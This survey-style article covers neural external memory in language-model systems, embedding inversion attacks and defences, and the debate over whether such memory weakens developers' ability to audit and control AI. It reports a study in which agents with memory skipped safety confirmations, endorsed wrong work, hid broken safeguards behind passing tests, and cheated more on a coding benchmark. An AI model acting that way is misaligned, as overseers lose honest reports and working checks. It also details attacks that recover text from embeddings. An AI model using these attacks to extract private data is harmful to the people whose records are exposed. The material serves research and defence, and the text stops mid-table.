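# Opaque Neural External Memory in Language-Model Systems

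## What counts as neural external memory, and what reading it would mean

External memory is any state that a language-model system keeps outside the model's trained weights and reads back later. Much of it is ordinary text, such as a file of notes or a summary of an earlier conversation. A growing share is neural external memory, which consists of numbers that no person wrote and no person can read directly, such as the vectors in a search index or intermediate results that a model saves to avoid recomputing them. People can copy, move and delete these numbers like any other data. It is less clear whether people can read them, partly because "read" covers several different abilities.

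### Weights, activations and attention

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and in most deployed models they then stay fixed. When someone uses the model, the software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, depend on both the input and the weights, and they are lost when the computation ends unless software saves them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A model's context window is the longest sequence of tokens it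 can process at once.

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that compute in vectors where others would write words, describes the same process as a path out of language and back. Tokens become points in a continuous space, the layers move those points, and only the last step turns them back into tokens. A person can check a sentence at either end, but the individual numbers in between do not correspond in any straightforward way to anything a person would name.

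Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention, which lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. At each layer the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a record, and the value like the record's contents. For the token at position $t$, with query $q_t$, the output of attention is

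$$\text{out}_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$ and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and the exponentials turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0, the shares come to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output is mostly a copy of the first token's value. A transformer does this many times in parallel at every layer.

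The key and value at position $i$ depend only on tokens up to $i$, so they do not change as the text grows. Serving software therefore saves them in a KV cache and computes only the newest token's vectors at each step. Attention uses earlier tokens only through their keys and values, so any vectors placed in the cache will affect the model much as text would, even if they were not computed from text. Several of the stores below depend on this.

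### The stores

Text is the obvious medium for memory, and the main argument for replacing it is efficiency. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a survey of memory compression, notes that a longer input requires more computation before the first word of output and a larger KV cache afterwards, and that realistic inputs contain much repeated or obsolete material that dilutes the evidence. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, add that vectors can preserve fine-grained signals that a written summary would lose. They also list as an advantage that such memory is not exposed in plain text, but this same property makes the system hard to audit.

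| Store | What is saved | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Source text usually kept beside it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector store | One embedding (a fixed-length vector) per passage | An encoder model, often separate from the model that answers | Until someone deletes the record | Usually, since the system must hand over the passage itself |
| KV cache | Keys and values for every past token, at every layer | The model itself, while processing its input | One request, or longer if the server keeps it for reuse | Often, in the conversation log |
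| Compacted session history | A shorter item in place of a long history: readable text or an encrypted block | A model, at the request of the application or provider | The rest of the session, sometimes beyond | Depends on whether the application keeps the old log |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors found by training | An optimiser working from training examples | Until someone replaces it | There is no source text, only training examples |
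| Compression tokens | A few learned vectors, or their cached states, that stand in for a passage | A model trained to compress | As long as the passage stays useful | Sometimes; the saving comes from not processing it again |
| Latent memory module | Vectors computed from an agent's past experience | A trained component attached to the model | Across steps, and in some designs across tasks | Varies, often not |
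| Recurrent state | A block of numbers of fixed size | The model, which updates the block at every token | One sequence, unless software saves a copy | Not by the model; the application may have a log |
| Fast weights | The weights of a small network that changes during use | An update rule that runs on the input | One sequence or session, longer if saved | Not by the module; the application may have a log |

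The boundary of external memory is partly a matter of convention. Hu and colleagues sort agent memory into token-level memory (visible, editable units such as text), parametric memory (information stored in parameters) and latent memory (information carried in activations, cached keys and values, or similar vectors). Parametric memory in the model's own weights falls outside the definition above. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, are harder to place, and fast weights are harder still. Titans includes a small network that keeps learning while the model runs. Hu and colleagues classify it as latent memory because the system uses the vectors that this network produces. Under the definition above, Titans has external memory whether that memory is classified as latent or parametric.

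Vector stores involve a different kind of overlap. Hu and colleagues classify such retrieval systems as token-level memory, which makes sense because the model that answers receives text. But the embeddings that determine which text it receives are as opaque as anything else in the table.

Gou instead classifies memory by whether an item takes part in the current computation. Soft prompts and live KV caches do, but a vector index or a stored summary does not until a system retrieves it, encodes it afresh and puts it in front of the model. KV caches that a server has moved to cheaper storage fall in between, because the server can bring them back with little more than a data transfer. Gou draws the line because the two ways of fetching memory need very different amounts of resources, but the distinction also matters for readability. When a system retrieves text and inserts it, the words pass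 through the prompt, where they can be logged. When a system recalls states that are already encoded, it moves only numbers, so nobody can look up the words at that point unless they were saved when the states were written.

### The white-box argument and state outside the weights

The readability of these stores bears on a well-known argument for optimism about controlling AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) compares training a neural network with raising a child. Parents cannot observe most of what happens in a child's brain or set its 100 trillion synapses, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, which sometimes produce the opposite of what they wanted. Belrose argues that developers, by contrast, have "full read-write access" to a network's internals and can analyse or alter them at almost no cost. This access lets them run backpropagation, an algorithm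 that computes how to change all the weights to most improve the network's performance on a criterion they choose. Gradient descent repeatedly computes these changes and adjusts the weights accordingly. Belrose concludes that training would tend to remove a hidden hostile plan, because gradient descent can act on the plan as on any other part of the network, the plan does not improve performance on the criterion, and training favours simple solutions that perform well.

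Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the case later that year in the essay *AI is easy to control*. They added that testers can run a model through many simulated situations and reset its "memories" each time, so every trial starts from the same place and the model cannot adapt to the testers.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) thought that the terms "white box" and "black box" were doing more harm than good, and replaced them with two statements he hoped everybody could accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view every weight and activation and run gradient descent on them. The second is that if the model reliably answers "apple", it might still take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana". This does not refute Belrose, whose argument relies only on access, since an optimiser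 can correct a network that nobody understands. But the argument offers less to someone who wants to know what a particular store contains.

Byrnes's other objection is closer to the subject of external memory. He expects future AI to learn continuously from experience, as brains do. Once such a system has read the morning newspaper, its weights differ from the ones the testers examined, so their results are invalid or at least open to question. He added that language models are not like that, which was fair to write in 2023. But a language model with frozen weights and a growing store is at least a little like that, because its behavior depends on both the weights and the current contents of the store.

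The worry is that the white-box advantage shrinks as more of a system's behaviour depends on the store. Developers can still copy a cached vector as easily as a weight, and can even compute gradients with respect to it. But the running system depends on a store that was not among the inputs used to train the weights, and testers may have used an empty or artificial one. One set of weights may also serve millions of people, each with a separate store, so a method that needs a month of expert attention per object could be used on the weights but not on every store.

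A commenter on Byrnes's essay, evidently Belrose, replied that testers can include learning in the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in various environments and seeing what happens. Another commenter said that someone who had studied him closely for a year would not have to start again because he had read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but thought the right comparison was with how a person's values change over years. For memory stores, the disagreement is about whether the stores that testers build resemble the ones that accumulate in use, which could be measured. The longer a store lasts and the more varied its sources, the less safe it is to assume that resemblance.

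A respectable opposing view is that moving state out of the weights makes a system *easier* to govern. Updating knowledge in the weights requires retraining, which is expensive and tends to damage older knowledge. Separate modules can be added, removed or swapped without disturbing the base model, as Hu and colleagues observe, and an operator can roll back a bad update. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats persistent memory as a security boundary in its own right, with explicit controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion, and recommends that whatever persists be minimal, reviewable and revocable by default. It lists poisoned memories and leaks of private data among the dangers, but concedes that the evidence does not show how common they are in deployed systems. *MemAudit* (2026) offers a method for tracing an agent's harmful behaviour back to suspicious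 memories after the fact and removing them. Its stated limits are that it can fail to repair dense poisoning or harm that nobody noticed, and that overzealous filtering could erase memories that are merely unusual.

This view is strongest on wholesale deletion. Wiping a store requires no understanding of its contents and leaves exactly the model that the developers tested, whereas removing one fact from a set of weights offers no such assurance. Wiping also restores the reset that Belrose and Pope relied on, though it loses everything useful in the store. The view is weaker on selective repair, because an auditor who wants to delete only the bad records has to tell them from the good ones, and a store of vectors that no reviewer can interpret is not reviewable in practice. Deletion may also be incomplete. Gou points out that writing to memory copies information rather than moving it, and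 lists verifiable deletion and tracking derived representations among the unsolved problems of forgetting. An operator who deletes a document may leave behind its embedding, its cached keys and values, and a summary that draws on it.

### Recovery, description, prediction

Recovery means reconstructing the source text from which a model computed the stored numbers. It is the easiest test to score, since one can compare the reconstruction with the original. When the stored numbers are embeddings, researchers call this "embedding inversion". Recovery does not apply to a soft prompt, which never had a source text.

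Description means stating truthfully, in words, what the store holds. It requires less than recovery in that a paraphrase is enough. But it also requires more, because a vector may have kept only part of its source text, or may reflect what the model computed *about* the text, and a true description would have to mention that. A fluent description can be wrong, so checking it takes evidence beyond the description itself.

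Prediction means saying what the reader model, the language model that takes the store as input, will do with it. This depends on the reader model as much as on the store; Gou notes that cached states computed in advance are tied to one version of a model. A crude way to find out what a store does is to load it into a copy of the model and watch. This shows what happens only on the inputs one tries, while the test concerns inputs that nobody has tried.

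Even when a memory store is easy to recover and describe, its effects on behavior can be hard to predict. This is true even of plain text, such as a note recording that a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up. The note needs no recovery, and its meaning is clear. Yet *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of agents that learn from harmless interactions, found that a request of this kind led agents to act without checking when later tasks had high stakes. Someone who had read only the note would probably have expected nothing worse than fewer confirmation prompts during clean-ups. The study also found that a request for kindness led agents to endorse incorrect work, and that a legitimate repair to a software test led them to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. Stronger models were not protected. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass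 only by cheating, the stronger Claude models cheated more with memory than without it.

The study found failures both in writing memories and in acting on them. A careful reader could have spotted a writing failure, such as a note that said "skip confirmation" but left out "for this clean-up". Reading the note would not have revealed the problem if the note was accurate and the agent applied it too broadly. The experiments used mostly one family of models, in fairly short scenarios designed to bring out harm. They therefore show that being able to read an agent's memory does not always make its behavior predictable, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

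### Tools for reading vectors

Most of the available tools for examining memory made of vectors come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers built these tools for activations, and each gives a different kind of evidence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a vector, such as whether the vector came from French text. If a weighted sum of the vector's numbers can predict the property, the information is present in an easily accessible form, but this does not show that the model uses it.

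The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of a model and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The result is a ranked list of tokens. This makes sense only for vectors in the same space as the model's layer outputs, so the logit lens can't be applied directly to embeddings from a separate encoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes a dense vector as a few active features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the vector from them. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These names are hypotheses, and the reconstruction always loses some of the original vector.

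Activation patching tests whether an internal vector causally affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one vector from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. A change shows that the vector carries information that matters to that behaviour, but does not show what the information is.

A verbaliser describes internal vectors in natural language. It may be a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, or a procedure that inserts a vector into a prompt and asks the model to explain it. Of the five tools, it is the closest to what people usually mean by reading. It is also the one that most easily misleads, because a language model will produce a plausible description whether or not the vector supports it.

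## Recovering text from the vectors in an embedding store

Text recovered from embeddings can be checked in a way that verbalisers don't allow. Anyone who can run the encoder can embed a proposed reconstruction and compare the result with the stored vector. A fluent but wrong reconstruction will usually produce a different vector.

Many vector stores keep each passage beside its embedding, so anyone who can read the vectors can also read the text, and inversion is unnecessary. An auditor can confirm that a vector belongs to a passage by embedding the passage again. Inversion matters when vectors are sent elsewhere without their text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted search services in which the data owner keeps the documents and uploads only embeddings, and the server answers a query with the index number of the best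 match. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, one of these researchers gives the owner's view, which is that no text ever leaves the company and the vectors look like random numbers. Inversion also matters when a document is deleted but its embeddings remain.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

Early attacks recovered words without their order. Song and Raghunathan got back 50 to 70 percent of a sentence's words in 2020, according to the summary in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Morris and colleagues went after the whole text and treated the problem as a search. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ the stored vector, the attacker wants

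$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

where cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and lower the further their directions diverge. Trying every text is hopeless, since 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 allow roughly $2^{480}$ combinations. The attacker can, however, submit texts to the encoder and collect the vectors, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. The method, vec2text, uses this access twice, first to train two models and then to steer them:

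1. The first model, the inverter, takes the stored vector, which a small network spreads over 16 input positions, and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the stored vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and writes a revised text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the experiments.

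The version that works best uses a beam search over whole texts. In each round, the program generates several revisions of each candidate text and keeps the several whose embeddings are closest to the target.

One worked example is a sentence from a recent Wikipedia article about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had his name, the country and the month of birth right but the year and town wrong, and its similarity was 0.85. The second had the correct year and profession but still the wrong day and a garbled town. The third differed from the original only by a missing comma, and the fourth matched it.

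Morris and colleagues embedded 32-token Wikipedia passages with GTR-base, an open encoder that outputs 768 numbers. The first guess at a passage almost never matched it in full. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact matches to 40.6 percent, and beam search raised them to 92.0 percent. Two further experiments show that this accuracy depends on the stored vector and not only on the decoder's ability to write Wikipedia-like prose. A corrector that was not given the embedding of its own guess got only 4.2 percent of passages exactly right after 50 rounds, against 52.0 percent for one that was. Starting from random tokens was almost as accurate in the end as starting from the inverter's guess. Morris and colleagues also inverted 32-token extracts from clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones. The method recovered 89 percent of full names and 26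 percent of the extracts exactly.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the released models rather than training new ones, so their study checks the measurements more than the training method. On the main test they got 94.0 percent exact recovery, slightly better than the original. On 81-token passages encoded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 they got 8.1 percent, compared with 8.0 in the original. But on 32-token passages from the same encoder they got 4.8 percent, where the original paper reports 60.9. The original team never released the decoder it used for 32-token texts, so Seputis and Langerak substituted one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. The mismatch therefore does not count against the original figure, but it does show how closely a decoder is fitted to the lengths of its training texts. On collections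 unlike the training data, their scores were generally lower than the original ones, which they attribute to possible differences in model versions and to original samples as small as 90 texts.

They also tried passwords from a leaked list, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. The 128-token decoder recovered 36 percent of the easy passwords exactly, 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones, while the 32-token decoder for GTR-base recovered none. A decoder might guess "sandy13" from patterns learned in training, but that is a much less plausible explanation for recovering even a few of the hard passwords, so the vectors must sometimes preserve spelling as well as topic.

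### Newer encoders and harder text

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new vec2text models for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base as a baseline. Training used about 8.8 million web passages and, by their estimate, about 770 GPU-hours. They then inverted the embeddings of 800 texts, each 60 to 80 characters long, in each of five categories. The categories were general instructions that users had written for a language model, user-written instructions selected by health keywords, a language model's paraphrases of the general instructions, lines from Wikipedia, and short snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL.

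Each cell below gives the percentage of exact matches (ignoring capitalization and surrounding whitespace), followed by BERTScore F1, a 0 to 100 measure of similarity that uses another language model to compare words in context.

| Text | GTR-base (768 numbers) | mistral-embed (1,024) | text-embedding-3-small (1,536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 / 93.7 | 31.6 / 96.2 | 47.4 / 97.9 |
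| General instructions | 11.1 / 92.5 | 18.5 / 93.7 | 24.5 / 95.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 / 91.1 | 12.6 / 88.7 | 19.8 / 91.5 |
| Wikipedia lines | 9.0 / 87.4 | 9.9 / 89.0 | 14.4 / 90.7 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 / 60.9 | 7.0 / 47.1 | 9.8 / 67.7 |

In every category, the most text was recovered from the OpenAI encoder's vectors. These are also the longest, but Elaasar and Lopes do not conclude that length is the cause, because the encoders differ in many other ways and GTR-base beat mistral-embed, which has longer vectors, on one measure for paraphrases. They suggest that health questions were recovered well because people phrase them in stock ways ("What are the symptoms of..."), though no experiment isolates this. Code was recovered worst, and in one example a Python function that added two numbers came back with a return statement that would not run.

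The high BERTScores on prose need careful interpretation. Another printed example turns a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults into one about its symptoms and treatment. The output reveals the record's topic, which may be all a thief wants, but it would mislead an auditor who needs to know what the record asks. Elaasar and Lopes also did not run a control with shuffled vectors or no vector, so they cannot say how much of the score comes from what the decoder tends to write regardless of the vector. The missing control probably matters less for exact matches, since a decoder that ignored its input could hardly reproduce a quarter of 800 varied instructions word for word.

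They also list other limits. They used one attack and one training run per encoder, and reported no confidence intervals. They did not measure recovery of names or numbers separately, and the health texts are prompts, not patient records. The attack was weak by the standard of 2023, with at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. Their decoders were also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but had to invert texts of perhaps 15 or 20, the same mismatch that hurt Seputis and Langerak's reproduction. A more patient attacker would probably get better results than those in the table.

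### Why long passages resist

A single vector has enough storage capacity for long passages, so lack of room does not explain why they are hard to recover. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each holds 24,576 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 needs 15 bits, so 32 tokens need 480 bits, 128 tokens need 1,920, and the vector has room for more than 1,600 tokens. Real text needs even fewer bits, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. But capacity is only an upper limit on what the vector can keep. Encoder training rewards similar vectors for related texts and does not directly reward keeping the exact wording.

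Recovery nevertheless falls steeply. The next table gives token F1 scores for texts from public retrieval benchmarks. Token F1 measures the overlap between recovered and true tokens, regardless of order, on a scale of 0 to 100. All scores are for the ada-002 encoder and decoders for up to 128 tokens.

| Collection | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Seputis and Langerak |
|---|---|---|---|
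| Quora questions | 15.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal1M | 23.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| SciFact abstracts | 127.4 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The rows differ in text length, but the decoders also trained on MS MARCO, which helps explain why recovery in that row is still so good at 72 tokens. At the bottom of the table, the decoders recover at most about half the words, and few of those are in the right order.

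Exact matches decline partly because longer passages have more tokens to get wrong. For ada-002, exact recovery was 60.9 percent at about 32 tokens, which corresponds to 98.5 percent accuracy per token if errors were independent. At that rate, about 28 percent of 81-token passages would be recovered exactly. The measured figure was 8 percent, so something else also gets worse with length.

The search method may be one reason longer passages are harder to recover. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the target but only 8 percent were exact, so little feedback remained to guide corrections even though many words were still wrong. This would be expected if each token has less influence on the vector of a longer passage. Many encoders average one vector per token, so a token's direct share of the embedding is 1/32 in a 32-token passage and 1/128 in a 128-token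 one. Beam search raised exact matches on 32-token texts from 14.8 to 60.9 percent with the same vectors and trained models, so the vectors contained enough information to recover many texts that the simpler search got wrong. At 81 tokens, beam search raised exact matches only from 3.4 to 8.0 percent.

Another possible cause is the decoder's training. Seputis and Langerak found that each of the two released decoders worked best near the length it was trained on, 32 or 128 tokens, and did worse on shorter or longer text. Finally, the encoder may drop some wording from long passages, in which case no decoder could restore it. Neither team ran an experiment that separates these causes. Morris and colleagues expected better systems to recover longer text, since they saw no sign that different texts with nearly identical embeddings were a problem. But they did not test beyond 128 tokens, and popular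 encoders accept thousands. The evidence therefore supports near-complete recovery of a sentence and recovery of much of a paragraph's vocabulary, but it is not enough to estimate recovery for a page.

### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text assumes the attacker knows which encoder produced the vectors, can query it freely, and has a large collection of texts with their embeddings. Later methods relax these assumptions. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares what several of these methods require.

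ZSInvert needs no training. It has an existing language model write candidate texts, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target, and then generates paraphrases and corrections of the best one. The attacker needs only the stolen vector and query access to the encoder that produced it.

ALGEN, a few-shot method from 2025, starts with a generator that turns the attacker's own embeddings back into text. The attacker can train this at leisure on public data. To use it on someone else's vectors, the attacker finds a matrix that converts one kind of embedding into the other. Suppose the rows of $V$ are the victim encoder's vectors for a few texts and the rows of $A$ are the attacker's vectors for the same texts. The standard way to fit such a matrix is to choose the $W$ that minimises

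$$\lVert VW-A\rVert^2$$

and then feed $eW$ to the generator. This only works if the attacker knows which rows correspond. Raelijohn and colleagues describe the attacker as holding a small number of leaked vectors without their documents, plus query access to the encoder, whereas *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* lists a few leaked pairs among the things that suffice for the later attacks. The difference may not matter much, because someone who can query the encoder can manufacture pairs by embedding texts of their own choosing.

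Zero2Text (2026) creates its own pairs of text and vectors during the attack. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds some of them with the victim's encoder and uses the results to update a linear map between a local encoder and the victim's. The attacker then uses this map to score further candidates. The method needs no leaked pairs or prior training, but the attacker must be able to query the victim's encoder throughout.

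Attackers cannot always query the encoder. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on systems that supply retrieved documents to a language model, describes transferable attacks as meant to overcome this practical obstacle. One of these, TEIA, uses a small leaked set of texts and their embeddings to train a substitute encoder. Its results are modest. In the figures that Raelijohn and colleagues reproduce for OpenAI embeddings of short question-answering texts, TEIA scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.14 for an older attack.

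In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which removes the need for pairs as well. It learns to translate between two encoders' embedding spaces from two separate sets of vectors with no text in common. Each vector passes through a shared intermediate space. Training aims to make translated vectors statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the target space, to make a vector translated there and back match the original, and to keep similar texts similar after translation. The attacker needs a large number of the victim's vectors and a rough idea of what sort of text they encode, such as English emails. The output is good enough to classify documents and infer facts about them, but it falls well short of verbatim recovery.

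Keeping the encoder's identity secret offers limited protection, too. Raelijohn and colleagues consider a search system that returns only an unordered set of documents. They compare that set with the set each candidate encoder would retrieve for the same query, and eliminate any candidate whose set differs. Nonsense strings and other odd queries separated the candidates well. The method assumes that the attacker can obtain the same documents and that the true encoder is among the candidates, which is plausible for public collections and commercial services.

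### Defences and their cost to retrieval

The simplest defence adds random noise to each number before storage. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects vec2text and retrieval. They scored text recovery with BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap in short runs of words, and retrieval with NDCG@10, a 0 to 1 measure of how well a system ranks its ten best results. The last column gives an upper limit from information theory on how much information remains. A vector of length 1 with $d$ numbers and noise of size $\lambda$ can retain at most $\frac{d}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{d\lambda^2}\right)$ bits.

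| Noise $\lambda$ | Retrieval (NDCG@10) | Recovery (BLEU) | Bits that could survive, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 24,576 (the storage format) |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | about 3,970 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | about 1,460 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | about 70 |

The body of the paper says that retrieval survives noise of 0.1, but its full results show retrieval surviving at 0.001 and collapsing at 0.1. Noise of 0.01 looks like a good tradeoff, since it reduces retrieval quality by 2 percent and prevents most of the text recovery. Noise of that size moves a 768-number vector by about 0.28, more than a quarter of its length, but the direction is random, so the vector's similarity to any one query changes by only about 0.01. Retrieval depends on those similarities, while the decoder uses the whole displaced vector, so the noise harms recovery much more than retrieval.

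The same geometry helps an attacker, who can also compare similarities. If a near miss has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the correct text, the correct text leads by 0.01 without noise, and noise of 0.01 typically changes that lead by only 0.0014. An attacker who scored candidates against the noisy vector would still prefer the correct text almost every time, provided the search found it. The noisy vector can also carry 1,460 bits, three times what 32 tokens need. Morris and colleagues had trained their decoders only on clean vectors. They warned that training on noisy ones might restore some accuracy, and that someone could still infer a patient's treatment from a reconstruction with a low BLEU score.

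Rounding the stored numbers is an even easier way to make text harder to recover. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits instead of 32 and found retrieval almost unchanged on five benchmarks, while the BLEU score of the recovered text on one of them fell from 59.1 to 19.0. On the shortest texts it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The rounded vector still has 6,144 bits, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the drop. The drop is also surprisingly large. If the largest number in a unit-length vector is around 0.15, rounding introduces errors of about 0.0003, less than the noise that lowered vec2text's score by only a tenth. A decoder trained on rounded vectors might undo much of the damage, a possibility that Seputis and Langerak also raise.

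A secret transformation is meant to protect the vectors without reducing retrieval quality. One proposal multiplies every stored vector and query by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that the attacker can remove the secret by rescaling each vector to length 1, and they treat this defence as equivalent to none. A secret rotation is harder to undo. If $Q$ is the rotation matrix, then $(Qa)\cdot(Qb)=a\cdot b$, so every similarity and search result stays the same. But a rotation is a linear map, which is what the alignment attacks estimate. With 768 suitable pairs of plain and rotated vectors, an attacker can solve for $Q$ directly. The attacker might find such pairs if some documents in the store are public and it is possible to tell which vectors belong to them. Translation methods that need no pairs might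 weaken the secret further.

Feng and colleagues propose a different approach, SHAQ. A language model writes queries that a user might type to find each document. The system keeps ten of them, chosen to cover different aspects of the document, and stores their embeddings in random order in place of the document's embedding. A separate table maps each embedding back to its document. An attacker who inverts a stored vector recovers a query about the document rather than the document itself.

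A comparison of shadow queries with noise of 0.01 covered ten benchmarks, using 32-token documents and the GTR-base version of vec2text. Recovery, measured as word overlap from 0 to 1, averaged 0.91 without a defence, 0.40 with noise and 0.27 with shadow queries. Retrieval quality averaged 0.431 without a defence, 0.429 with noise and 0.415 with shadow queries, which lowered it by more than 0.06 on two benchmarks. With shadow queries, the index also holds ten vectors per document instead of one. An attacker who knew the whole scheme and tried to piece documents together from several queries reached a recovery of 0.34, which narrows the advantage over noise. The noise figure comes from a decoder that was not trained on noise.

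Word overlap may also be the wrong measure of what recovered queries reveal, because the queries have to carry the document's meaning for retrieval to work. Feng and colleagues print the ten queries for a medical abstract, and one is about whether overproducing a named protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma. Anyone who recovered that query would learn the document's subject and a good part of its finding.

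Of these defences, only encryption hides the meaning of the stored text. With homomorphic encryption, a server can compute similarity scores on encrypted vectors without decrypting them, and the search results stay essentially the same. Searching takes much more computation, however. Ordinary vector databases are fast because an index lets them skip most of the records, but a server that must not learn which records resemble the query generally has to process all of them. Encryption would also prevent an auditor without the key from recovering the text, just as it would a thief, so an owner who encrypts the vectors needs to keep the documents somewhere that an auditor can reach.

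## What embedding dimensions mean and why a retriever picks a record

Recovering a record's text shows what the reader model will receive if a search returns that record, but not which queries will return it. A note telling an agent to skip confirmation matters a good deal if the search returns it whenever someone asks to delete files, but not if the search never returns it. In a vector store, which records a query returns depends on the embeddings, so the prediction test must first predict the search results for a given query before it turns to the reader model.

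Anyone with the encoder can easily find which records a retriever picks for a particular query by embedding the query and running the search. Predicting the results for untried queries is harder, and seems to require some idea of what the numbers in an embedding stand for.

### How an encoder learns to score

A retrieval encoder usually starts as a pretrained language model and then learns from pairs, each made of a query and a passage that answers it. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) notes that current encoders typically train with a contrastive objective, which rewards the encoder for scoring the right passage above the wrong ones. In its usual form, for a query $q$ with correct passage $d^+$ and a batch of passages $d$, training minimises

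$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{d}\exp(s(q,d)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and $\tau$ is a small constant. The search later ranks records by the same $s$.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. A query has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), passage A has (0.8, 0.6, 0) and passage B has (0, 0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, B scores 0 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.64, and the search returns A first. With $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 0.04 if A is the correct passage, and training changes the embeddings little. If B is correct, the loss is 3.24, and training pulls the query's embedding towards B's and away from A's.

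The loss depends only on the scores, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so nothing in the objective ties the first number to any topic. Half of A's score comes from the first number and half from the second, but that split doesn't by itself explain why A matched. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tested how interpretable single numbers are in SimLM, an encoder with 768-number embeddings. For each number, they took nine passages that activated it strongly, added one random passage that did not, and asked a language model to find the intruder. It succeeded 46 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so single numbers aren't pure noise, but an explanation built on them would be poor.

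### Sparse autoencoders trained on embeddings

The same test gave 86 percent when Park and colleagues replaced the raw numbers with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their recipe is fairly typical:

1. Embed a large collection. They used about 8.8 million web passages and 0.5 million search queries from MS MARCO, a standard retrieval dataset.
2. Train a network that turns each embedding $h$ into activations $z$ for 24,576 features, and then rebuilds the embedding as $\hat h=zW_{\text{dec}}+b$. Each feature has its own direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $b$ is a constant vector.
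3. Enforce sparsity by keeping only the $nk$ largest activations in each batch of $n$ embeddings and setting the rest to zero. An embedding then has about $k$ active features on average.
4. Minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, plus a small term that revives features which have stopped activating.
5. Label each feature by giving a language model the 30 passages that activate it most strongly and asking for a description of one to eight words.
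6. Search with the reconstructions in place of the original embeddings, to see how much of the retriever's behaviour has survived.

The table gives the results for four values of $k$. The error is a fraction of the error from always guessing the average embedding. MRR@10 is the average, over many queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct result, or zero if the top ten contain none.

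| Active features ($k$) | Reconstruction error | MRR@10 | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | none | 0.411 | 46% (single numbers) |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 86% |
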